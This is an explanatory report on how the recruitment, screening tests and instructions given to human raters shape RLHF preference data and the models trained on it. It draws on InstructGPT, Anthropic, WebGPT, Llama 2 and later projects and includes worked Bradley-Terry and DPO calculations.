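# How rater screening and instructions shape the preference data used to train AI models

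## How raters' comparisons become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. A developer pays people to compare answers, trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then adjusts the original model until its answers score well with the second. Papers call these people annotators, labelers or crowdworkers; this report calls them raters. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write a program to check the result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story. Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not a story's creativity, pace or plot.

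RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on text into three parts: instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which mainly uses RLHF and related methods; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks that a program can grade. According to Lambert, preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Human raters are still involved in it. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge outputs, although these companies had the strongest models and could have used those as judges.

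### One prompt, from recruitment to comparison

InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is an early project with unusually full documentation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage. One of its example prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose the model produces two answers. Answer A lists five small changes the person could make in their present job. Answer B suggests that the loss of enthusiasm may be a reason to leave, and lists five ways to prepare for that.

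Before any rater compared two outputs, OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them with a screening test that partly measured their agreement with the researchers, and gave them written instructions on what makes an output helpful, truthful and harmless.

Those criteria come, with one change, from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of uncertainty, including about itself. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and refuses to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues chose the three words because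 they are simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want from such a system. They also considered "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction. They called the criteria subtle and ambiguous, expected them to conflict, and wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. OpenAI replaced "honest" with "truthful" because researchers can check a model's statements against the world but not against what the model believes.

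Using the instructions, the rater reads the prompt, tries to infer what its writer wanted, and ranks between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each stating that one answer is better than another. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so a set of about 33,000 prompts could yield many times that number. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues assigned most comparisons to only one rater each.

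Researchers then clean the comparisons. The InstructGPT researchers dropped ties, and later projects do more. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgments of each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with a separate option for "neither response is valid". They threw out any pair for which even one rater chose that option. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that were closest together, and threw out the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The label was the rounded average of the three. Suppose five raters give our two answers −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The procedure keeps −2, −2 and −1, so the label is −2, meaning that A is better. The label does not record that two of the five raters preferred B.

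Wang and colleagues removed pairs with large disagreement because, they said, the task was probably too subjective or raters had missed something. A filter based only on the spread of the scores cannot distinguish these two cases. GPT-3 once answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin by claiming that pumpkins are strong magnets. A comparison between that answer and a sensible one is a clear item, meaning that nearly all careful people will agree on it, and a dissenting vote most likely means that the rater was careless. The career question is a contested item, where careful people disagree because they value different things.

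Researchers filter preference data by sample or by rater. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several media, quality control removed 38% of the samples, 15% because raters could not agree on which output was better. *Reward Lightning* (2026) planted test pairs among the real ones in its video preference data, at a rate of 5%, and discarded the data of any rater who failed them.

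### From choices to scores

Developers reduce the raters' comparisons to a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer, and the rejected answer. They train a reward model on this list to score any answer to any prompt, including answers no rater has seen. They usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number.

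No rater ever supplied such a number, so the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. With r(A) for the score of answer A, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in this form:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]. This is the logistic function, written σ, of the gap between the two scores. Solving for the gap gives

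r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

which is the log odds that a rater prefers A. If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a majority of 99% gives 4.6.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and Ouyang and colleagues average it over all the pairs in a ranking, so that a ranking of nine answers does not outweigh a ranking of four. Take ten raters, seven for A and three for B. If the model gives A and B the same score, the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 0.85 it falls to 0.61. With a gap of 3 it climbs to 0.95, because the three votes for B have become very improbable under the model and each now costs a great deal. The minimum lies exactly where σ(gap) = 0.7, so under these conditions the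 score gap records the split among the raters.

But when a pair has only one rater, as most did in InstructGPT, the data can't show that 70% of raters would prefer A. Taken alone, a single vote for A would push the gap up without limit, since the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Only contrary votes on similar pairs prevent this, and if cleaning has removed them, nothing keeps the gap near 0.85, the value that corresponds to a 70% preference. When the data do contain the disagreement, reward models can learn it quite well. Askell and colleagues found that on comparisons of summaries, all but their smallest preference model were well calibrated, meaning that answers the model gave a 70% chance of winning did win about 70% of the time.

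Another property of the formula is that it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both scores changes no probability, so the comparisons can't show whether A and B were both good or both poor. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, choosing it so that answers written by their raters scored 0 on average.

### From scores to behaviour

The last step changes the language model. It receives fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached) and writes answers; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. If nothing limited this process, the model could drift towards strange texts on which the reward model's scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

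average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues start from. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the best model writes A 2.33 times as often as B, which matches the raters' ratio of 70 to 30. With β = 0.1, the factor is 2.33 to the tenth power, or roughly 4,800, so the model almost always writes the answer that a moderate majority of raters preferred. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the model in the same direction, and the size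 of the shift depends on β, which the developer chooses and raters never see.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without training a reward model first. If the scores determine the best model's probabilities, then one can also run the equation backwards and read the scores off the probabilities. The score of an answer becomes β ln(trained probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels, and the loss becomes

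loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(winner)/p₀(winner)] − β ln[p(loser)/p₀(loser)])

where p is the probability under the trained model and p₀ under the starting model. Each comparison now raises the winner and lowers the loser directly, and it does so most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the standard procedure. The comparisons are the same ones, though. Choices about recruitment, instructions and cleaning reach the model just as they did before, with one fewer stage in between.

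### How much raters agree

Developers seldom have an independent record of the right answers, so they usually report how much raters agree with each other. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report a rate of 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data. The rate was 77.3% among held-out raters, who took no screening test and whose judgments served only to test the result. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, in which the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of the items.

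A rate of 73% sounds better than it is, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Chance-corrected measures subtract this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

When agreement is corrected for chance, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater picks the first answer half the time, expected agreement is 0.5, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters becomes (0.726 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.45. Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha also works when not everyone has judged every item. A weighted version counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than one between two mild ratings.

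Reported agreement between raters varies widely. *Reward Lightning* gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, measured on 1,000 pairs. *Omni-Reward* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for a small group of PhD students working from explicit written criteria. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which they credit partly to strict recruitment and partly to the removal of outlying judgments and of pairs with high disagreement. Because removing these raises measured agreement, the higher figure does not establish that their raters agreed far more than those in other studies.

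More fundamentally, high agreement doesn't show that the raters' judgments are sound. Raters who had all learned the same house rule would score close to 1 on these measures even if the rule were bad. On a contested item, a low score may accurately reflect a real difference of opinion. Whether disagreement is a fault in the data depends on what the judgments were supposed to represent.

### What a rater's judgment stands for

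Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three answers to that question, and argues that most projects never choose between them.

Designers may use raters to extend their own judgment. They know, or could work out, which answer to the career question they would choose, but they don't have time to go through tens of thousands of prompts, so they hire people to choose as they would. In that case, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the designers can simply overrule it. If the raters split seven to three, some of them misread the assignment, possibly the majority.

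Raters may instead supply evidence that gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether small changes at work restore enthusiasm, which a careers adviser may know better than a software engineer. Using more raters helps with questions of fact. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. The evidence can also concern opinion, such as which of the two answers most people would want to receive. In that case, a 70 to 30 split is the finding rather than a sign of error.

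In Coyne's third role, raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave, somewhat like a small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. One paid rater clearly lacks this authority. On this argument, a group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consents to be bound by its decisions, though Coyne concedes that this consent is seldom explicit. He also considers the objection that people who answer to the designers cannot have authority over them, and replies that governments set up agencies that operate independently and even supervise them. The comparison holds only as long as the developer leaves the raters independent, since an agency would not be independent if the government could dismiss its members for disagreeing. Coyne accepts that a project that selects raters for agreement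 with its designers therefore cannot also claim that they speak for the public.

Each role has consequences for four decisions that every project has to make. The sample questions are Coyne's.

| Role | Whom to select | How to word the question | How to check the work | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would; drop those who diverge | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels (the answers the designers treat as correct); agreement among raters | One winner per pair; disagreement is noise |
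| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement among raters | One winner per pair is usually defensible |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who judge public opinion well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share on each side |
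| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

Dropping a rater who matches the gold labels on only 60% of the test items improves the data if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but biases the sample if they are meant to report what the public thinks. That bias grows with each further rater dropped for the same reason. Whether a screening rule or an instruction counts as a distortion therefore depends on the raters' role. The same is true of the complaint that raters do not resemble the wider population, which is serious if they represent public opinion or hold authority, but which Coyne calls "simply misplaced" if they stand in for the designers.

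No single role suits every question. Coyne would leave the assistant's tone largely to its designers, since it is their product, and treat medication doses as matters of fact. He would consult community opinion about offensive language and let a representative group decide whether a model should take a stance on a politically disputed matter. He recommends splitting the judging into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and rules. This costs more, and he acknowledges that somebody must still decide how much each dimension counts in the final score, which again raises the question of whose judgment to use. The scheme is also conceptual, and Coyne leaves it to future experiments to measure how strongly a question's wording pushes raters into one role or another.

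### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues address this question in a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", where they name several groups. The model is aligned to the raters, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, whose preferences were shaped by the instructions, by being paid and by who was paying them. It is also aligned to the researchers, and through them to OpenAI, because they wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. Finally, it is aligned to OpenAI's customers, because their prompts determined what the raters judged. These customers were an unusual group, drawn for most of the project from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees.

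Coyne classes the project as a case of extension, and the researchers' own words support him, as does their soft requirement of 75% agreement with their labels. But in other ways the raters were giving evidence about other people. They had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues admit that the inference could be wrong. The researchers also wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise. A rater told to make sure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless could reasonably have applied OpenAI's standard, a personal one or the public's. Coyne thinks that such instructions leave a dataset with a mix of all three, and suspects that they help explain the low agreement rates in the field. That is plausible, but nobody has yet separated this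 effect from the simpler explanation that many of the items are contested.

Anthropic's project of the same year relied more on the raters' own judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers largely let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and did not filter workers by agreement, which Coyne reads as treating the workers' judgments as evidence. But they too kept a chat channel open for discussing hard cases, which let some of the researchers' own views into the data.

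Neither project gave its raters authority. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the researchers, the raters or the customers are the right source of preferences, and they say that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once. Coyne worries about less frank developers. A company that presents its raters as independent experts or the voice of the public, while screening them for agreement with its staff, appears to hand over part of the responsibility for what the model does but keeps most of the control.

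## How raters are recruited and tested

Ouyang and colleagues report the criteria and pass marks they used to choose InstructGPT's raters, along with a survey of those who passed. Earlier language projects had mostly asked raters to judge summaries. InstructGPT's prompts covered a much wider range of tasks and included some controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted raters who would notice sensitive content and respond to it well.

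### InstructGPT's screening test

Candidates took three tests and filled in a self-assessment. For the flagging test, the researchers collected prompts and outputs, marked the sensitive ones, and measured how often a candidate marked the same ones. They counted anything that might arouse strong negative feelings as sensitive, including sexual, violent, political and judgemental text. For the ranking test, candidates ranked several outputs for a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared that ranking with their own. For the writing test, candidates replied to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7.

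The self-assessment was a single question: "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive material across many subjects and cultures. They explain that they could not legally hire contractors on demographic grounds, so they asked this question instead. Responses could not be scored against a known correct answer. Applicants may be wrong about what offends people in a particular culture, and the researchers describe no check for this.

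The pass marks were soft thresholds of 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised records, and they do not report how many people they turned away. The test can have changed the group very little if nearly everyone passed, but it may have changed it a great deal if only one candidate in ten did.

OpenAI's researchers supplied the reference answers for all three tests, which is easier to defend for some items than for others. Nearly everyone would recognize a threat of violence as sensitive, so a candidate who missed it was probably not paying attention. But the ranking test used real customers' prompts, and some of those have no agreed best answer. If a researcher preferred the five small changes at work to the advice on preparing to leave, a candidate with the opposite preference would lose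 as much agreement with the researcher as one who chose the magnetic pumpkin over a sensible answer.

The self-assessment was meant to produce a mixed team, which conflicted with the ranking test's preference for people who thought like the researchers. A candidate might know a culture that nobody else on the team knew but agree with the researchers only 70% of the time. The soft cutoffs made it possible to admit such a person, though Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether they did.

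None of this applied to the held-out raters, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired from the same two sources.

### Who passed

Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, so each person accounts for about five percentage points in most of the results. Fourteen were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had at least an undergraduate degree, including seven with a master's. Men and women were about equal in number. The published percentages for nationality are consistent with 18 people: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe.

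Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as coming mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. The nationalities reported in the survey support that only if Bangladesh, a South Asian country, is counted as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Americans make up 7 of the 18, and adding the Bangladeshis brings the total to 11. More than half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian, but the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry, so some Bangladeshis may have chosen the nearest option. About half the team didn't answer the survey, so it can't establish the makeup of the whole group.

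On Coyne's account, none of this is a defect if the raters were only extending the researchers' judgment. But the researchers also wanted a team sensitive to different demographic groups, and a young, highly educated group has obvious gaps in that respect.

### From outside quality control to the researchers' own answers

OpenAI had tried a more hands-off approach three years earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues left quality control to Scale AI, which adapted its usual system to subjective tasks and very fast turnaround, and sometimes checked raters against a small number of gold labels from the researchers. Raters picked the best of four texts, so random guessing would match a researcher's choice 25% of the time. The researchers later found that they agreed with the raters 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summaries.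 According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, Stiennon and colleagues later attributed weaknesses in the resulting summaries to low-quality feedback.

For that later work, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with the raters. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters to do the same. After discussing the disagreements, they wrote instructions for a larger group recruited through Upwork, Scale and a second labelling company, Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept on.

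This design both trains raters and tests them. A rater who passes may have shared the researchers' taste from the start or learned it during training, and the final score is the same in both cases. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants raters to extend its own judgment, but it makes the passing raters' answers hard to interpret as evidence of what people prefer, because some of their agreement with the researchers comes from the training.

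Testing continued after admission. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with one another. The researchers also occasionally did comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements in a chat room, in office hours and on video calls, and fired the lowest performers. On the subset of data with the most researcher labels, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can raise agreement by revealing something that one person overlooked or by leading people to adopt a shared convention.

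Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding data from raters with poorer agreement did not help their reward model. This counts against heavy filtering of raters who have already passed the entrance threshold, but it does not show what would have happened if the researchers had admitted everyone.

The raters in this project also differed from InstructGPT's, although OpenAI ran both projects. Of the 21 raters here who answered a survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and 62% were women. Stiennon and colleagues argued that as tasks become more contested, the rater group should include people the model will affect. But their entrance test measured only speed and agreement with the researchers.

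### Trial work and writing samples

Some projects judged candidates by reading their work. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and cite references for its answers. Each comparison took raters about ten minutes because they had to check whether the references supported the claims. The researchers hired 10 people through Upwork and 46 through the data-labelling company Surge AI, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree. Each candidate worked for a few paid hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

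Unlike an agreement score, a manual check can show the researcher that a candidate who chose the "wrong" answer had read the references carefully and had a good reason, or that a candidate who chose the "right" one had skipped them. The drawback is that the researcher's standard is unstated, and Nakano and colleagues give no pass mark for the trial. They did, however, monitor agreement on about 100 comparisons that the researchers and every rater completed. The final rates were 74% between researchers and raters and 73% among raters.

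Bai and colleagues at Anthropic screened raters by reading samples of their writing, which they found simpler than checking labels, and did not test candidates' judgments. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better at telling which answer was more helpful or more harmful. They opened the task to US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who held Amazon's "master" qualification. From the roughly 20 most prolific workers, they then kept those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. They hired others through Upwork after a similarly light check, and banned a small number of people for very poor work.

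The researchers conjectured that good writers would also be good judges, but the results don't settle the question. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects. But these workers were largely free to interpret the criteria themselves, and people with that freedom will probably disagree with the researchers more often than people who trained on the researchers' answers, so the low agreement may not be evidence against the conjecture.

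These two projects also show that the number of raters is a poor guide to how many people's preferences are in the data. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data. The roughly 20 workers whom Bai and colleagues examined had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data at that point. Screening out one of these heavy contributors changes the data far more than screening out someone who would have left after a week.

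### Pass marks and answer keys

Meta selected raters for *Llama 2* (2023) through four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and candidates needed 90% on the opening part to continue. The second required them to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and to score 4 out of 5 on written examples. In the third, candidates graded answers and ranked alternatives across 31 questions, and had to match the preferences of Meta's own team on more than 26. In the last, they wrote replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

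Matching 27 of 31 answers means 87% agreement, which is well above InstructGPT's 75% and above the 73% at which Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other. Pass marks on different questions aren't strictly comparable, and Meta's questions may have been easier. If most of them had clear answers, the test removed people who were careless or had misread the guidelines. To the extent that the answers were contested, it admitted people whose taste was unusually close to that of Meta's team. An outsider can't separate these effects from the pass mark alone, and would need to know how much the team members agreed on each question.

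Academic projects have used much smaller answer keys. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), one researcher completed 17 rating tasks, and the team used those answers as a stand-in for the correct ones. To qualify, candidates had to stay within one point of those answers and disagree significantly with other workers on no more than 20% of the items they shared. Fifty-six people qualified. With three raters per text, someone who often disagrees significantly with the other two will fail the second condition even if they read every text carefully.

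*RLHF Deciphered* names two standard criteria for screening raters: agreement with other raters, which is meant to ensure consistency, and agreement with experts. In most of the projects above, the "expert" was a researcher who worked on the project. These researchers know what the task requires and what the instructions were meant to say, but they have no special knowledge of what a stranger wants to hear about a stalled career, so their answers to that kind of question are no more authoritative than a rater's.

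### From 200 candidates to eight

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) give the clearest account of how many people each screening stage removes. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate summaries. The ratings were not used to train a model, but the methods are close to those of RLHF projects.

In the qualification task, workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as coherence and faithfulness to the source, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which catches people who click without reading. Workers who made at most one mistake could move on to an "endurance" task of ten batches, which took about an hour in all.

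| Stage | What it required | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Location in the United States, more than 1,000 approved tasks, approval rate of at least 99% | 200 |
| Attention check | Following the highlighted instruction | 138 |
| Qualification | At most one mistake against the researchers' ratings | 26 |
| Invitation | Accepting the endurance task | 19 |
| Endurance | Rating 40 summaries | 12 |
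| Final task | Completing 30 further batches within a week | 8 |

The attention check results strongly support some kind of screening. All 200 workers had nearly perfect approval records on the platform, yet 62 failed to follow a highlighted instruction. Their answers would have been noise no matter what a rater's judgment is taken to represent. The eight workers who finished the final task agreed with one another far more than unscreened workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had met the entry conditions but taken no test.

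Passing the screening did not show that raters' judgments were right. On 50 questions from the final task, the correlation between the scores of the raters who passed and expert judgments was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is wide enough to include both close agreement and strong disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their procedure does not guarantee correctness. One of the twelve people who passed both stages had submitted most batches in less time than it takes to read the articles, so the tests did not screen out every careless worker either.

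People also left for reasons other than errors. Of the 26 who qualified, seven declined the endurance task, which paid $7.50 an hour, and another seven started it but did not finish. Willingness to do long, repetitive work at that rate therefore helped determine whose judgments remained, although nobody set it as a criterion of good judgment. Researchers have good reasons to want workers who will finish a job, but people with better-paid alternatives or less time to spare are more likely to drop out, which leaves their preferences out of the data.

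Residence is a cruder filter, applied before any test. Zhang and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* accepted workers from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Bai and colleagues tried the general and international Mechanical Turk workforce and found the data considerably worse, but they relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. Such limits are a reasonable shortcut when raters check English grammar, but they exclude most of the people who might answer differently when the question is what counts as offensive.

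### Specialists since 2025

Wang and colleagues noted that developers were hiring specialists, which suggests that developers now place more weight on credentials. Recruitment companies such as Mercor supply them with people who have professional qualifications. An ordinary crowdworker won't notice some of the mistakes a model can make when it drafts legal arguments or suggests a diagnosis.

A credential differs from an agreement test because someone outside the company sets the standard. A doctor had to satisfy a medical school and a licensing body, so the developer can learn something from her when she contradicts its staff. Credentials suit Coyne's case of raters who supply evidence about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine. They work poorly for contested questions, because a medical degree gives its holder no special standing on whether an assistant should sound warm or blunt,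 or on how much risk an adult patient may choose to take.

Screening can still filter out useful knowledge when a company hires specialists. If it recruits doctors and then drops those who disagree with gold labels that its engineers wrote, it loses some of the independent knowledge it paid for. How much it loses depends on who writes the gold labels and on what happens when a specialist challenges one.

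Projects have also continued to recruit crowd workers through qualifying tests. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a study in which people marked errors in machine-written text, tested 230 candidates and invited 50 to the main job, of whom 45 accepted. The pass mark was an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of a candidate's marks that are correct with the share of the correct marks that the candidate found. Other projects keep testing people after they have started, as *Reward Lightning* did in 2026 with its planted pairs.

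### What developers disclose

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind the largest commercial models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey covers about three years of releases, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Chalkidis searched each family's documents for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, whether it considered their demographics, and whether it filtered the data afterwards.

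Chalkidis found that developers mostly explain the form of the task, such as whether raters compared two answers or edited one. They say little about how they selected and trained raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the data. They also document data filtering poorly. The gap is wider in recent work, and Chalkidis warns that not reporting how human feedback was collected can hide the labour behind it. For the first version of Claude, he found no documentation except Anthropic's research papers from 2022, so he relied on those.

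The survey is a working paper by one researcher, and it measures what companies publish, so a company that says nothing about its raters may still select them carefully. Companies may also stay silent for commercial reasons, since Chalkidis notes that preference data can give a developer an advantage over its competitors. Some details about human raters may be missing because developers increasingly train on judgments from AI models.

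Even so, the silence prevents outsiders from answering the question that Coyne's three roles raise. If a company reports that thousands of experts rated its model, a reader can't tell whether those experts corrected the company's view or had to match it to keep their jobs. To find out, the reader would need to know who wrote the reference answers, what the pass mark was and how many candidates failed. OpenAI's 2022 appendix gives the first two without printing the test questions, so a developer can disclose that much without helping future candidates cheat.

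## What screening does to the preferences that remain

In an agreement test, careful candidates with different values lose points, just as careless ones do. OpenAI didn't publish the questions in InstructGPT's test, so outsiders can't calculate how many careful people it turned away. A hypothetical test can still show how the effect arises and what determines its size.

### An invented test with a 75% cutoff

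Suppose researchers write gold labels for a test of 50 comparisons, 35 clear and 15 contested. Candidates must match at least 75% of the labels, which means 38 of the 50. The 75% figure is InstructGPT's soft threshold, and the rest of the example is hypothetical.

All careful candidates match the gold label on 90% of the clear items, since even careful people slip. They differ on the contested items. Type A shares the researchers' values and matches on 80% of them. Type B values other things and matches on 20%. Their expected scores are

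type A: (35 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.8) / 50 = 43.5 / 50 = 87%

type B: (35 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.2) / 50 = 34.5 / 50 = 69%

Individual scores vary by chance around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 items if the items are independent. About 99% of type A and 10% of type B therefore reach 38. Someone who answers at random scores 25 on average and passes less than once in 5,000 attempts, so the test does keep out people who click without reading.

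Screening also changes the mix of careful people. Suppose 60% of applicants are type A and 40% are type B, and the test passes 99% of type A and 10% of type B. Then 0.6 × 0.99 = 59.4% of applicants are type A and pass, while 0.4 × 0.10 = 4% are type B and pass, so the remaining pool is about 94% type A. If 80% of type A and 20% of type B take the researchers' side of a contested item, screening raises support for that side from 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of raters to 76%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

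Under the Bradley-Terry model, screening widens the gap between the two answers' scores from ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 to 1.16. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the difference. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the best model for the unscreened raters writes the researchers' favoured answer about 11 times as often as the other one, while the best model for the screened raters writes it over 100,000 times as often. A check on clear items would not detect this, because support for the gold label on those items is 90% both before and after the test.

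A candidate who pays attention only some of the time and matches 69% of the gold labels on both kinds of item has an expected total of 34.5, the same as type B's. Researchers therefore can't use the total to distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with different values. The half-attentive candidate has a somewhat higher chance of passing, about 18%, because their score varies more.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. With 45 clear items and 5 contested ones, type B raters would average 83%, about 96% of them would pass, and the pool would barely change. With the original items and a cutoff of 87%, the level Meta required in one of its tests for Llama 2, about half of type A raters would fail and almost no type B raters would pass.

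### Scoring clear and contested items separately

The researchers could avoid the problem by applying a pass mark, say 28 out of 35 (80%), to the clear items alone.

| Candidate | Matches on clear items | Matches on contested items | Expected total | Pass with 75% overall | Pass with 80% on clear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90% | 80% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Type B | 90% | 20% | 69% | 10% | 98% |
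| Half-attentive | 69% | 69% | 69% | 18% | 11% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | almost never | almost never |

Both careful types now pass equally often. The pool stays 60% type A, support for the researchers' side stays at 56%, and the score gap stays at 0.24. The developer can keep contested items in the test to learn the views of the raters it hires, but the answers no longer affect who passes.

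Someone first has to separate the clear items from those people disagree on. A few researchers with similar backgrounds may agree on an item that would divide a wider group. It is safer to give the items to a varied group, use planted instructions to remove anyone who isn't reading, and call an item clear only if nearly everyone who remains agrees on it. This costs money before the main work begins.

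A score on clear items also misses raters who judge the obvious cases correctly but guess on the difficult ones. To catch them, researchers could show some contested pairs twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. A rater with a settled preference will usually choose the same answer again, while one who guesses will do so half the time.

A developer who wants raters to extend its own judgment, the first of Coyne's roles, may reasonably keep the contested items in the score, because that developer uses the test to produce the move from 56% to 76%.

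### InstructGPT's held-out raters

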